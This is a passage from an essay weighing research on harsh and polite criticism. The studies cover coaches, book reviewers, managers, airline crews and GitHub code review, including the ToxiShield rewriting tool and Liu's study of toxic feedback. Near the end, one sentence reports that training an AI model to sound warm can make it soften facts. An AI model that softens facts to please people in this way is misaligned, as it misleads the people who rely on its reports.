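Staw and colleagues also say that the field results don't establish cause and effect. Regression to the mean could also explain them. A good team that plays unusually badly in the first half will probably play closer to its normal standard in the second, whatever the coach says. If coaches shout most when a team has played below its ability, shouting will seem to work. Adjusting for the score and the teams' records removes only some of this problem, because a coach can also react to things the score doesn't reflect, such as a lazy defence.

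In a follow-up experiment, 283 people with experience of school or college sport heard part of a real half-time talk that was mildly, moderately or highly unpleasant. All the talks came from one coach. Listeners expected the team to try less hard after the highly unpleasant talk than after the moderate one, but they didn't expect significantly more effort after the moderate talk than after the mild one. The experiment therefore supports the warning about too much anger better than the case for some anger, and it measured listeners' expectations, not teams' actual effort. Peter de Goey told DW's *How negativity motivates players* that the research is "not a license to be a jerk", and advised managers not to show frustration every time.

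Gerben van Kleef and colleagues have run experiments in which anger changed real performance. In a 2009 experiment, which Staw and colleagues discuss, an actor playing a team's leader commented on the team's work in a computer simulation. All 35 teams heard the same advice, but the actor looked and sounded angry in one version and cheerful in the other, and ended by saying which he was. Teams whose members strongly wanted to understand their situation did better with the angry leader, while those whose members cared less about this did better with the cheerful one.

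This design separates tone from content better than almost any other in this area, but it had no calm leader for comparison. Teams with the cheerful leader thought he was more satisfied with them, so they may have seen less need to improve. In that case, the angry leader got better results because the cheerful leader's smile contradicted the advice, and a leader who gave the advice in a neutral voice might have done just as well.

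The effect of anger on performance also depends on personality. Van Kleef and colleagues, in *On Angry Leaders and Agreeable Followers*, found that teams of less agreeable people performed better when the leader expressed anger, while teams of more agreeable people performed better when the leader expressed happiness. Agreeable people with an angry leader felt the most overworked, which helped to explain the difference. A reviewer who did well under harsh criticism may therefore be wrong to assume that it would help a colleague.

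### Trying harder and judging correctly

A half-time talk is mostly about effort. The players already know how to defend, and the coach wants them to do it with more energy. A code reviewer usually wants the author to notice something, such as that some customers have no saved card. Extra effort may help an author who was careless, but it helps much less if the author didn't know such customers existed.

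The simulation that van Kleef and colleagues used in 2009 falls somewhere between physical effort and thinking, since teams had to decide which targets to attack as well as act quickly. So we can't say that anger helps only with physical effort. But in the experiments closest to debugging, the anagrams and the medical diagnosis, rudeness made people worse at thinking.

The two groups of studies also measured different behaviour. Staw and colleagues rated how displeased a coach sounded, and a coach can be furious about the defence without insulting anyone. The professor who asked "Can't you read?" was attacking the student. It's quite possible that displeasure with the work motivates people and contempt for them makes them perform worse. The useful part of the displeasure is learning that the work isn't good enough yet, and a reviewer can convey that to the payment page's developer without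 anger by writing "Fix this before merging".

### Why harsh critics seem clever

Some people trust harsh critics more because they assume that someone who is hard to please must know a lot.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this impression in a 1983 paper called "Brilliant but Cruel". According to Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014), Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same critic. She had edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was much more intelligent.

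The blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reprints the paper's abstract, which covers two studies. Readers rated negative book reviewers as less likeable than positive ones but more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges thought the positive review had better content. The reviews were negative about books and not necessarily hostile to their authors, so despite the paper's title, they concern blunt criticism at least as much as harsh criticism.

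The finding is old, rests on a small sample, and seems never to have been directly replicated. Earlier research had apparently found the opposite, which Amabile attributed to differences in method. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht tested a related belief on a much larger sample. They found that people tend to think cynics are smarter than others, but in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, the more cynical people generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability. This is only an analogy, because cynicism is a low opinion of human nature rather than of a particular piece of work, but it does show that a negative outlook can make people seem clever when they aren't.

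If negativity makes people look clever, some may be negative to impress others. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes two 1982 experiments by Amabile and Glazebrook, in which people gave harsher ratings when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. A new reviewer on a project full of famous programmers is in much the same position. Some of that reviewer's harsh comments may reflect nerves, and readers who mistake harshness for expertise will give them too much weight.

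None of this shows whether harsh critics are right. Amabile could measure how able a book reviewer seemed, but not whether the verdict was true, because a book review has no correct answer to check it against. Progress Focused also describes a study by Justin Berg in which circus professionals predicted how much audiences would like new acts, and those predictions could be checked. Managers, whose job was choosing among other people's ideas, did no better than laypeople and underrated the most original acts. Performers who created acts were better at judging their peers' work, though they overrated their own. Berg compared people by job rather than by how harshly they criticised, but his result is a reason to doubt that people who reject ideas for a living are especially good at recognising bad ones.

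A researcher could test harsh critics directly by planting bugs in a program, giving it to harsh and courteous reviewers, and comparing how many real faults and false alarms each group reported. The closest existing study is the one of scientific peer review described earlier, in which faulty criticism was more common in unprofessional reviews.

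## Does polite wording hide the fault?

The best case for bluntness is that people who try to be kind often leave out part of what they know. If a polite reviewer only hints at a security flaw and the author misses the hint, the flaw reaches customers, who would have been better off with a ruder reviewer who named it. This argument holds even if insults don't make anyone work harder.

Whether polite wording hides the fault depends on how the reviewer softens the comment. Courtesy changes the tone but not the claim. Hedging makes the claim sound less certain, and omission removes some of the facts.

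### One security flaw, softened three ways

Suppose a payment page's web address contains the saved card's record number, and the page doesn't check that the card belongs to the logged-in customer. The reviewer changes the number and sees a stranger's card details.

| Softening | Comment | What the author knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | "This is a security hole. Line 88 doesn't check who owns the card, so anyone can see another customer's card details by changing the number in the web address. Add an ownership check before merging." | The fault, how to trigger it, the harm, the fix, and that the fix is compulsory |
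| Courtesy | "Thanks for this. Line 88 doesn't check who owns the card, so anyone can see another customer's card details by changing the number in the web address. Could you add an ownership check? We need it before merging." | The same |
| Hedging | "Line 88 might not check who owns the card, so there's a real possibility that someone could see another customer's card details by changing the number in the web address. Perhaps add an ownership check?" | That there may be a fault, and that a fix might be a good idea |
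| Omission | "Thanks for this. Could you take another look at how line 88 loads the card?" | Where to look |

The courteous comment is as informative as the blunt one. The hedged comment mentions the same flaw, but an author reading it would think that nobody had confirmed the flaw, even though the reviewer had seen a stranger's card. Schaerer and Swaab (2019), in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, warn managers against the phrase "a real possibility" because people take it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. An author who reads it as 20% might reasonably leave the check for later.

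But hedging is misleading only when the reviewer is more certain than the comment suggests. A reviewer who has only read line 88 doesn't know whether another part of the program checks ownership, so "I can't find an ownership check" is more accurate than "This is a security hole". Removing every hedge would give authors more false alarms stated as facts.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

The most extreme form of omission is saying nothing. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people tend to pass on good news and keep quiet about bad news. They called this the "mum effect".

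*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment with 36 participants. While each one worked on a task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant should call home for either good or bad news. That person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, then arrived. All but one of the 36 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after the person asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

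In a 1972 follow-up, participants had news for one of two people who had left a waiting room. When that person returned, every participant passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85% said what kind of news it was. People were more willing to talk about the bad news with someone else than with the person who most needed to hear it. A reviewer does something similar by complaining about a change to colleagues but not to its author.

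The importance of the news may also affect whether people pass it on. In a 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. People returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. It is worrying that reviewers might likewise be most reluctant to report the worst faults, though inferring this from lost postcards is a big step.

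People may keep quiet to protect themselves or the other person. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance to share the result was 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much more strongly than fear of being blamed did. The situation was imagined, and people may care less about upsetting a colleague than a close friend, but the finding suggests that considerate people may be especially likely to hold back.

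Unlike Rosen and Tesser's participants, code reviewers report faults as part of their job. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to pass on budget decisions. The students chose to deliver refusals face to face more often than by memo or by telephone, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Head and colleagues also cite a 1979 experiment in which supervisors gave feedback to poor performers sooner than to good ones, although the performance level also affected how much the supervisors distorted their ratings. People whose job includes giving bad news will probably deliver it, but they may still distort it.

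Dibble cites a 1999 study by Sussman and Sproull in which people gave bad news more fully and with less distortion by email than in person. Code reviewers, who write their comments, may therefore leave out less than people did in experiments on conversations.

### Managers who think they were clear

A reviewer can also fail to convey a fault without realizing it. *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* (Schaerer, Kern and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies, with 1,883 participants in total, in which managers overestimated how well employees had understood their criticism. The "illusion of transparency" is the tendency to overestimate how easily other people can see one's thoughts and feelings.

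One of the studies surveyed 173 managers and 566 employees at an international nonprofit. The employees said how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and the managers guessed their answers. The employees saw their feedback as more positive than the managers expected them to, and the gap grew as the feedback got worse. A survey can't establish the cause, since employees might flatter themselves, but another of the six studies found that employee bias did not explain the gap. A combined analysis that included 11 of the team's unpublished studies put the effect at d = 0.43, a small to medium difference.

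INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers self sabotage when giving negative feedback* gives an invented but plausible example. A manager tells an employee who keeps missing deadlines that she is pleased with his progress and would like him to work on his time management. She thinks she has told him that he is harming the rest of the department and that deadlines aren't optional. He concludes that he is doing fine apart from a few minor issues.

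The manager misleads him more by leaving out the harm and presenting a requirement as a suggestion than by praising him. She could have thanked him and still told him about the harm and the requirement.

The experiments support this reading. Schaerer and Swaab had 117 MBA students play managers and deliver a review based on data about an employee's performance. When some of the students were warned that the employee would probably see the evaluation differently, the gap between what those managers meant and what employees understood disappeared. It also disappeared in another study when employees asked for feedback "as accurately as possible". Offering managers a $10 bonus if the employee could estimate their own rating made the feedback more accurate too. These methods made managers check whether the other person would understand, without telling them to be harsh.

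Reviewers therefore can't trust their own sense that a comment is clear. A reviewer who has just seen a stranger's card details appear on the screen will find "take another look at how line 88 loads the card" alarming, because they already know what is wrong with line 88.

### Who gets the softened version

People soften criticism more for some recipients than for others. The news report *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020) describes research by the psychologists Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas. In their first study, according to HRM Online, 182 people read six versions of a manager's feedback to an underperforming employee, along with the manager's real opinion. They overwhelmingly guessed that an employee who had received the kinder, less truthful feedback was a woman. This shows what people expect of managers, who may behave differently.

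In the second study, which measured behaviour, participants scored pieces of writing without knowing the writers' gender, and then gave feedback directly to a man and a woman. They raised their original scores for the woman's work and gave her more positive comments. The comments might have been harmless courtesy, but the raised scores would have led a woman to think her writing was better than the evaluator believed it was.

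Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this but weaker. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback* describes an analysis of published album reviews that adjusted for star rating and found that female musicians received about 10% more positive feedback than male musicians. The analysis is observational, and critics write mainly for listeners, so the result may not generalise well to criticism given directly to a person.

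If reviewers are gentler with women in this way, the women on a team may learn less from review than the men do. It would help to give women the same scores and list of faults that men would get for the same work, but not to add insults.

### Hints in the cockpit

An unclear warning can lead to much worse than a bad appraisal. On January 13, 1982, an Air Florida jet with snow and ice on it crashed into the Potomac River in Washington, D.C., shortly after take-off. A frozen instrument had given the pilots a false reading of engine power. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reproduces part of the conversation between the captain and the first officer, the second-in-command.

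While the pilots waited to take off, the first officer pointed out icicles, said that de-icing gave "a false feeling of security" and suggested checking the tops again. The captain replied that they would be leaving in a minute. During the take-off run, the first officer said that a reading wasn't right, and the captain insisted that it was. The first officer disagreed, then said "maybe it is", and finally said he didn't know, but he never told the captain to stop.

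A conversation like this could involve all three kinds of softening, but courtesy seems the least important. The first officer left out what he wanted the captain to do, and he withdrew his clearest statement within seconds. He may have done so because he was unsure, in which case the hedge was honest. A single crash also can't show that hints usually fail, because nobody investigates the flights on which a captain acted on a hint.

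In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) looked for a pattern in the cockpit recordings of eight airline accidents, including Air Florida's. They divided the recordings into 1,725 utterances and rated how softened each was. On their scale, "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is softened, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly softened. Another level covered remarks like "Listen, close that damn window right now". Six airline professionals who rated a sample agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

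When crew members raised a new subject, their remarks were on average more softened if nobody took the subject up than if somebody did. Proposals the captain didn't approve were also more softened on average than those he approved, though this comparison included only 62 proposals. Crew members softened their requests more when speaking to a superior, and less once the whole crew recognised an emergency.

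These results are observational and come only from flights that crashed. A first officer might speak more tentatively about a less urgent problem, or to a captain who already tended to ignore him, and either could explain why softened remarks failed more often. The scale also counts courtesy as softening. "Would you close the window?" is as clear as "Close the window", but it gets the same rating as a remark that is vague about what the speaker wants. So we can't tell from the study whether captains overlooked the polite remarks or the vague ones.

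Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, classified requests by how clearly they specify an action. They gave 157 American airline pilots eight written descriptions of mistakes by the other pilot, such as flying towards a thunderstorm, and asked them to write exactly what they would say. Captains mostly wrote commands, such as "Turn 30° right", while first officers mostly wrote hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which refers to the storm on the radar.

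Both captains and first officers were more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. Among first officers, more direct requests, including commands and suggestions, rose from 24% to 47%, but hints were still the most common. A similar study of 376 European pilots also found that captains were more direct than first officers, though the difference was smaller.

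These pilots wrote their answers at a desk, and Fischer notes that the answers show only their first attempt. A first officer whose hint failed might well say something clearer next. Still, the results suggest that people with less authority choose less direct wording even when they know the situation is dangerous. In code review, a junior developer who finds a flaw in a senior colleague's work is in a similar position.

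### Taking out the hostility

If softening a comment can remove its mention of a fault, removing hostility might do so too. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, July 2026) provides a partial test. It is a browser extension that checks a GitHub review comment while the reviewer writes it. A detector decides whether the comment is toxic. If it is, a second component names the kind of toxicity and explains the problem, and a third suggests a rewrite, which the reviewer can accept.

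The detector is a small language model trained to spot toxic review comments, using a collection of 10,120 toxic and 28,641 non-toxic ones. In a test on 3,877 comments, it missed 36 toxic ones, many of them sarcastic, and wrongly flagged 23 harmless ones, including the valid technical criticism "this thing is still just terrible, average of 9s".

That is an impressive result, but false alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. About a quarter of the test comments were toxic, far more than in real code review. The 23 false alarms are about 0.8% of the harmless comments. If 100 of 10,000 real comments were toxic, the detector would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag about 80 harmless ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. The share could be even higher, because Anindya and colleagues excluded harmless comments that contained swearing.

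Some comments counted as toxic in the study attack the code rather than a person. This category, "object-directed toxicity", includes a comment that calls a program's behaviour "wacky" and "bizarre". Counting such comments as toxic makes it easy to confuse blunt criticism with hostility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the AI model used to identify the kind of toxicity, correctly labelled only 10 of the 49 comments in this category and called 20 non-toxic.

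To train the rewriting component, Anindya and colleagues had GPT-4o, a larger AI model, rewrite each toxic comment respectfully while keeping its technical intent. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the pairs of original and rewritten comments. By an automatic measure, its rewrites reduced toxicity by 95%.

They measured how well each rewrite preserved the original's meaning by converting both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculating their cosine similarity. For lists a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is lower otherwise. The rewrites averaged 0.67.

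Cosine similarity isn't a percentage of meaning, although Anindya and colleagues describe the score of 0.67 as keeping about two-thirds of the original meaning. Removing an insult should lower the score even if the rewrite keeps every fact about the bug, because the insult is part of what the comment means. Deleting "before merging" from the comment about the card details might lower it only slightly, although the author would no longer know that the fix was compulsory. Both good and bad rewrites could therefore score 0.67.

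Human ratings are more informative. Two of the researchers scored 100 rewrites from 1 to 5 for how well each preserved the context, and the average was 4.16. This suggests that the rewrites usually kept the technical point. But the raters had helped build the tool, and an average of 4.16 could include a few rewrites that left out the fault entirely.

The error analysis of the rewrites covers leftover toxicity. Of 2,018 rewrites, 78 still scored as toxic, but the model had failed to remove the hostility in only 20 of those. In most of the others, the automatic measure had flagged something harmless, such as a variable with "disgusting" in its name. Anindya and colleagues didn't do a similar analysis of lost technical content, and they report no case in which a rewrite weakened the technical point. To find out how often that happens, researchers could show developers only the rewrites and test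 whether they can still identify each fault and its severity.

In the user evaluation, ten professional developers tried the extension for two weeks. Three used it frequently, five occasionally and two rarely. They rated it 4.3 out of 5 for ease of use, 3.0 for saving time and 3.5 for whether they would recommend it to colleagues. Some complained that it was slow or missed sarcasm. One pointed out that a reviewer can also mistreat someone by demanding huge, unnecessary changes, which no rewording would fix. The trial didn't measure whether authors understood the rewritten comments or fixed more faults.

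The reviewer sees the rewrite before posting it, so they can put back anything it has lost. The illusion of transparency could weaken this safeguard, since a reviewer who already knows the fault may think that a vague rewrite describes it clearly. The risk would be greater if a system rewrote comments without asking. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI agent that would monitor and regulate the tone of review comments. Such an agent would need a check that the comments still describe the fault.

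### Direct wording without hostility

Fischer and Orasanu also asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had made one of the mistakes and to rate how effective different corrections would be. Both captains and first officers rated "I think we need to deviate right about now" above the command "Turn 30° right", even when the risk was high. Adding a reason to a request raised its rating without making it seem less direct.

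The ratings somewhat favour tactful answers, because the definition of an effective correction included keeping a good atmosphere in the cockpit. They also measure opinion, and captains' opinions may be a poor guide to what works. Captains rated hints from first officers as more effective than commands from first officers, although there is a risk that a captain won't act on a hint. Some hints were very informative, however. "Clearance was to 9000!" contains no request, but a pilot who has flown past 9,000 feet knows immediately what is wrong.

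The preferred wording states an action and makes it the whole crew's responsibility. With a reason added, it gives an author most of what they need from a review comment, without hostility. Some developers say they prefer direct wording, and reviewers can be direct without insulting them.

The evidence supports directness, which means naming the fault, the harm and the required action, with as much certainty as the reviewer has. It gives much less support to hostility, which few of these studies examined. Goguen and colleagues included a level for angry remarks in their scale, but found them much rarer than softened ones. Reluctance to upset people is not the only source of vague criticism, since training an AI model to sound warm can also make it soften facts. No study has yet measured how often ordinary courtesy causes an author to miss a fault when the wording leaves every fact in place.

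## What does harsh code review do to a developer's next code?

An insulting review may still get a bug fixed, but it seems to reduce how much code the developer writes next. A November 2025 study by Liu, which draws on 231 million messages from 1.7 million software teams on GitHub, followed developers for four weeks after they received feedback. After toxic feedback, developers wrote an estimated 43% less new code, and their teams accepted a smaller share of it. This is the most direct evidence on harshness in code review, and it contradicts the idea that harsh reviewers train better programmers. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the method turns tiny differences between reviewers into large estimates.

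### Sorting the messages

The messages come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that keeps comments even after their authors delete them. Liu used the years 2017 to 2023 and included only teams that belong to organisations, to leave out hobby projects. Language models labelled each message as toxic or not, positive or negative, and constructive (specific and actionable) or not. In the teams that matter most for the study, 0.21% of reviewers' messages were toxic, 39% were positive and 31% were constructive.

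Some of the labels look wrong. One of Liu's examples of a toxic message is a reviewer's joke about his own backside, and another begins "You should just keep the file name, not the full file path". Mistakes like these matter more when toxicity is rare. If the model wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 messages, nearly half of the messages it labeled toxic would be errors.

### A reviewer's habits and a lottery

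Researchers could not randomly assign thousands of programmers to receive insults, so Liu studied the 3,457 teams whose scripts pick reviewers by lottery or rotation. Liu found these teams by searching for the scripts' configuration files. The teams have about 20 members on average and include some at Microsoft, Google and Intel.

Economists have used the same idea to study courts and patent offices. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain it with two patent examiners, one tough and one lenient, who are assigned applications by coin flip. Firms that get the lenient examiner win more patents for reasons unrelated to their quality. If those firms later invent more, the extra patents are probably the cause. The examiner's leniency is an "instrumental variable", meaning something that changes the treatment but is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.

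In code review, the instrument is the reviewer's habit of being toxic to other people. For developer i and reviewer j, it is

Z = (reviews by j of developers other than i that were toxic) / (all reviews by j of developers other than i)

Leaving out developer i matters, because i's own careless code might have provoked some of the insults. The estimated effect of toxic feedback is then

β = (difference in later output between developers with high-Z and low-Z reviewers) / (difference in how often those developers received toxic feedback)

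or, in symbols, β = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(T, Z), where Y is the developer's later output and T is 1 if the developer received toxic feedback that week and 0 otherwise. Liu compares only developers in the same team and year, and adjusts for how active they were the week before.

Suppose Alex and Sam review code for the same team, and Alex is toxic in 1% of reviews of other developers' code and Sam in 11%. In Liu's data, a 10-point gap in how often reviewers are toxic to others produces a gap of about 7 points in how often they are toxic to the next developer. Suppose also that developers reviewed by Sam later write 3.9% less code than those reviewed by Alex. To estimate the effect of a toxic review, we divide 0.039 by 0.07, which gives a fall of about 0.56 in the natural logarithm of the amount of code. Small differences in logarithms are close to percentage changes, but this one has to be converted.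 The developer writes e^−0.56 = 0.57 of the original amount, or 43% less code. These are roughly Liu's figures for the effect of a toxic review.

### The next four weeks

The table gives Liu's main estimates for three kinds of feedback, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Over the next four weeks | Toxic | Positive | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing any new code | −7.4 points (−15.0 to 0.2) | −3.3 points (−6.6 to 0.0) | −4.6 points (−6.6 to −2.6) |
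| Amount of new code, among those who wrote some | −43% (−70% to +9%) | −17% (−37% to +8%) | −7% (−20% to +9%) |
| Share of new code accepted | −9.1 points (−15.6 to −2.6) | +4.4 points (1.9 to 6.9) | −7.2 points (−8.8 to −5.6) |
| Share of changes merged as first submitted | −5.0 points (−13.6 to 3.6) | +2.2 points (−1.3 to 5.7) | −10.0 points (−12.0 to −8.0) |

The 43% is the study's best-known figure, but also one of its least certain. If toxic feedback had no effect on how much people write, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about 9% of the time. The fall in the share accepted, from an average of 69%, is much more certain, and even the favourable end of its interval is a fall of 2.6 points. On this evidence, it's hard to argue that toxic feedback makes developers' later code more acceptable to their teams.

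After a hostile review, developers seem to do less work overall, rather than switching to other work to avoid the reviewer. Liu found no significant increase in work such as answering users' questions, and no significant change in how much code they wrote for other teams. The code they do write isn't better for having taken more time.

### Why insults look useful in the raw data

Without the instrument, the result for quantity reverses. Developers who received toxic feedback then wrote 6.7% more code and did 8.3% more non-coding work than those who didn't. A manager seeing these figures could conclude that harsh feedback motivates developers.

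The most likely reason is that busy developers get more feedback of every kind. If 0.21% of messages are toxic, someone who receives 10 comments has about a 2% chance of getting at least one toxic comment, while someone who receives 100 has about a 19% chance. The second developer was writing more code before the insult and will probably write more after it. Even in the raw comparison, Liu adjusts for the previous week's activity and number of messages, but one week is only a rough measure of someone's productivity. Liu also suggests that reviewers may be ruder to people who can't easily find another job, and that those people respond by working harder.

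Many developers who defend harsh review are presumably generalising from something like the raw data. They remember productive colleagues who took a lot of abuse, and they may remember correctly.

### Praise and respectful criticism

Liu also estimated the effect of criticism that is negative but not toxic. Developers who received it wrote about 0.20 log points more code, an increase that was not statistically significant, and the accepted share of their new code fell by about 4 points. Liu concludes that the harm comes from abuse rather than from dissatisfaction with the work.

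That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The estimates for respectful criticism are almost exactly those for praise with the signs reversed. Praise lowered the amount of code by 0.19 log points and raised the accepted share by 4.4 points. We should expect this symmetry because the sentiment model has no neutral category and almost nothing is toxic, so nearly every message that isn't praise counts as respectful criticism, even one with little criticism in it, such as "We need a way to detect the cluster domain". The study therefore makes only one comparison, between praise and everything else. We can describe the result as praise raising quality by 6.4% or as criticism lowering it by about the same amount. We can't tell from it whether a blunt "this is wrong" does worse than a neutral comment.

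The gap between toxic and respectful criticism is also uncertain. The interval for toxic feedback's effect on acceptance runs from −15.6 to −2.6 points, which includes the 4-point fall after respectful criticism. The two differ more clearly in their estimated effects on the amount of code, which go in opposite directions, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. There is no sign here that reviewers have to avoid negative judgements to protect a colleague's output.

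Praise made developers slightly less likely to write any new code and reduced their non-coding work by about 12%. Praise without specific advice, such as "Looks good to me", raised the accepted share by about 9 points, while praise with specific advice lowered it by about 7. Developers who received praise also sent more positive messages to their colleagues, and the quality of their code for other teams rose by 5.8%. It is unknown whether praise from an AI reviewer would have the same effects. In November 2025, Liu's list of work in progress included a project on whether AI feedback can motivate people as human feedback does.

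### The cost of detailed comments

The most surprising result is that after constructive feedback, which reviewers are supposed to give, developers rewrote 49% more lines of their old code, and the accepted share of their new code fell by 7.2 percentage points, or about 10%. By contrast, in the education research described earlier, the most informative feedback had the largest benefits.

Liu attributes this to a shortage of time. A developer who has to answer twelve detailed comments on the payment page spends the afternoon on that page and hurries the next one. Reviewers don't lose that time themselves, so they may ask for changes that satisfy them but add little. Liu compares them to journal referees whose demands improve one paper and delay the next. An AI reviewer that can produce comments with almost no effort could easily make the problem worse.

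But the study doesn't measure whether the comments improved the code under review, which is their main purpose. If the twelve comments led to fixes for a crash and a security hole, that benefit might outweigh slightly worse code elsewhere for a month. We can't tell from Liu's data whether it did. Four weeks may also be too short for a lesson to change someone's habits.

"Quality" here still means acceptance, not freedom from bugs. Liu calculates it as

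quality = lines first submitted / (lines first submitted + lines rewritten)

"Lines rewritten" is the difference between the number of lines added in the first version and in the final one. If a developer submits 120 lines and the merged version has 200, then 80 count as rewritten and the score is 120/200, or 60%. Those 80 lines might be tests that a reviewer asked for, with nothing wrong in the original 120. If the developer instead replaces ten faulty lines with ten correct ones, the number of lines stays the same and the score is 100%.

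The formula's timing may also distort the score, because it counts new lines in the week a change opens but rewritten lines in the week a change closes. A developer who spends this week revising last week's payment page could therefore get a lower score for this week's new code, even if that code is perfect. Liu excludes the reviewed code from the analysis, which should prevent this for the page itself, but not for other old changes the developer is still revising. The share of changes merged as first submitted avoids the problem, and it fell by 10 points after constructive feedback, so the decline is probably not just a product of the formula. But this share measures how readily a team accepts code, and a team whose reviewers ask for many changes will accept less code from every developer.

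### Who leaves and who writes less

Liu matched developers' GitHub accounts to LinkedIn profiles to see whether the developers quit. Toxic feedback raised the chance of leaving the firm within two years by an estimated 33 percentage points, while positive feedback lowered the chance of leaving the industry by 7 points.

Liu calls these estimates preliminary, and they are hard to accept at face value. Only about 15% of developers in the sample changed firms within two years, so the estimate implies that toxic feedback in one week more than triples the rate, to nearly half. About 8% left the industry, so a 7-point fall would mean that praise in one week prevents almost all such departures. More likely, the estimates also reflect other aspects of working with particular reviewers. A developer who gets a hostile reviewer once will often get the same one again, and the toxicity model may miss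 most of that reviewer's sarcasm. Hostility could then still be driving people away, but over months rather than through a single message. The evidence is weaker for projects as a whole. *Toxicity as a Threat Multiplier in Open Source Projects* (Sokiyna and Sharma, 2026) followed 18,301 GitHub projects and found that more toxicity didn't predict fewer active contributors on average, though it did in projects that were already losing people.

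Liu also found that toxic feedback lowered the acceptance of new code more among people who had been on the team for over two months than among new arrivals, and more in hierarchical teams. The drop was similar for developers with good and poor records, which counts against the view that only weak programmers mind.

Differences by race and gender are larger but much less reliable. White developers wrote about 66% less code after toxic feedback, and Asian developers about 30% more. The finding about Asian developers depends on roughly 800 cases of toxic feedback, based on about 110,000 observations and an average toxicity rate of 0.76%. Liu suggests that attitudes to blunt criticism differ between cultures, but the study doesn't measure attitudes, and it used a program to guess each person's race from their name. Men wrote about half as much code as they otherwise would have. The estimate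 for women was an increase of 0.85 log points, which would more than double their output, but it is so imprecise that it isn't statistically significant and tells us almost nothing.

Liu also compared developers' first exposure to toxic feedback with later exposures and found a fall in code of about one log point in both groups, nearly twice the 0.56 for everyone together. An overall effect would normally lie between the effects in its parts, so the size of the main estimate probably depends a good deal on which observations are included.

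### One-fifth of a line

The reason for this fragility is that most reviewers are almost never toxic. Liu ranked reviewers by their habits and found that moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th raised a developer's chance of receiving toxic feedback by only 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the effect by that difference gives the gap in output that such a move would produce:

0.56 × 0.002 = 0.0011 log points, or about 0.1%

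The typical developer who wrote any code in the four weeks wrote about 150 lines, so the difference is less than one-fifth of a line. 0.1% of a 160-hour working month is about 11 minutes.

This matters because reviewers at the two percentiles may differ in more than toxicity. Suppose the more toxic ones also answer questions a little more slowly, and each developer loses 11 minutes a month as a result. The method would then yield a 43% effect for toxic feedback, even if the insults did nothing. The same calculation for the other kinds of feedback shows how unusual toxicity is.

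| Kind of feedback | Difference in exposure, 10th to 90th percentile reviewer | Effect on share accepted | Implied difference in share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.2 points | −9.1 points | −0.02 points |
| Positive | 31 points | +4.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Constructive | 41 points | −7.2 points | −3.0 points |

A hidden difference between reviewers would have to change acceptance by 3 points to explain the result for constructive feedback, but by only 0.02 points to explain the result for toxic feedback.

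The comparison is somewhat unfair to Liu, because using the 10th and 90th percentiles leaves out the most toxic 5% of reviewers, who send 60% of the toxic messages. The average reviewer in this part of the study handled 44 changes. At a toxicity rate of 0.76%, that works out to about a third of a toxic review per reviewer, so most reviewers probably have none on record, and the estimate depends heavily on a small, hostile minority. For someone like Sam, who is toxic in 11% of reviews, the expected loss is about 4% of a developer's code, or six hours of work a month, which slow replies alone are unlikely to explain.

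Even so, people who insult their colleagues in one review out of nine probably have other faults as reviewers. They might reject more changes, demand more revisions or refuse to explain themselves. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' patent example, the design works only if the examiner affects the firm solely through the decision on the patent. They consider this reasonable unless examiners do other things, such as giving the firms advice, which is most of what a code reviewer does.

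Liu's own figures show that reviewers affect developers' output through much more than their messages. Liu scored each reviewer by how other developers' output changed after meeting that reviewer. Developers assigned to a reviewer in the better half wrote 53% more code than those assigned to the worse half, but the number and wording of reviewers' messages accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the scores. If reviewers really differ this much, the whole result could arise because toxic reviewers tend to be very slightly worse in other respects.

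### The checks

Liu ran several checks for this problem. Toxic reviewers and others got developers with similar experience and recent activity, and similar shares of bug fixes. The results barely changed after adjusting for the reviewer's gender, race, seniority, followers and recent activity. When Liu adjusted for how much praise and detail reviewers usually gave, the fall in code stayed at 0.55 log points, but the fall in the share accepted shrank from 9 percentage points to about 7.

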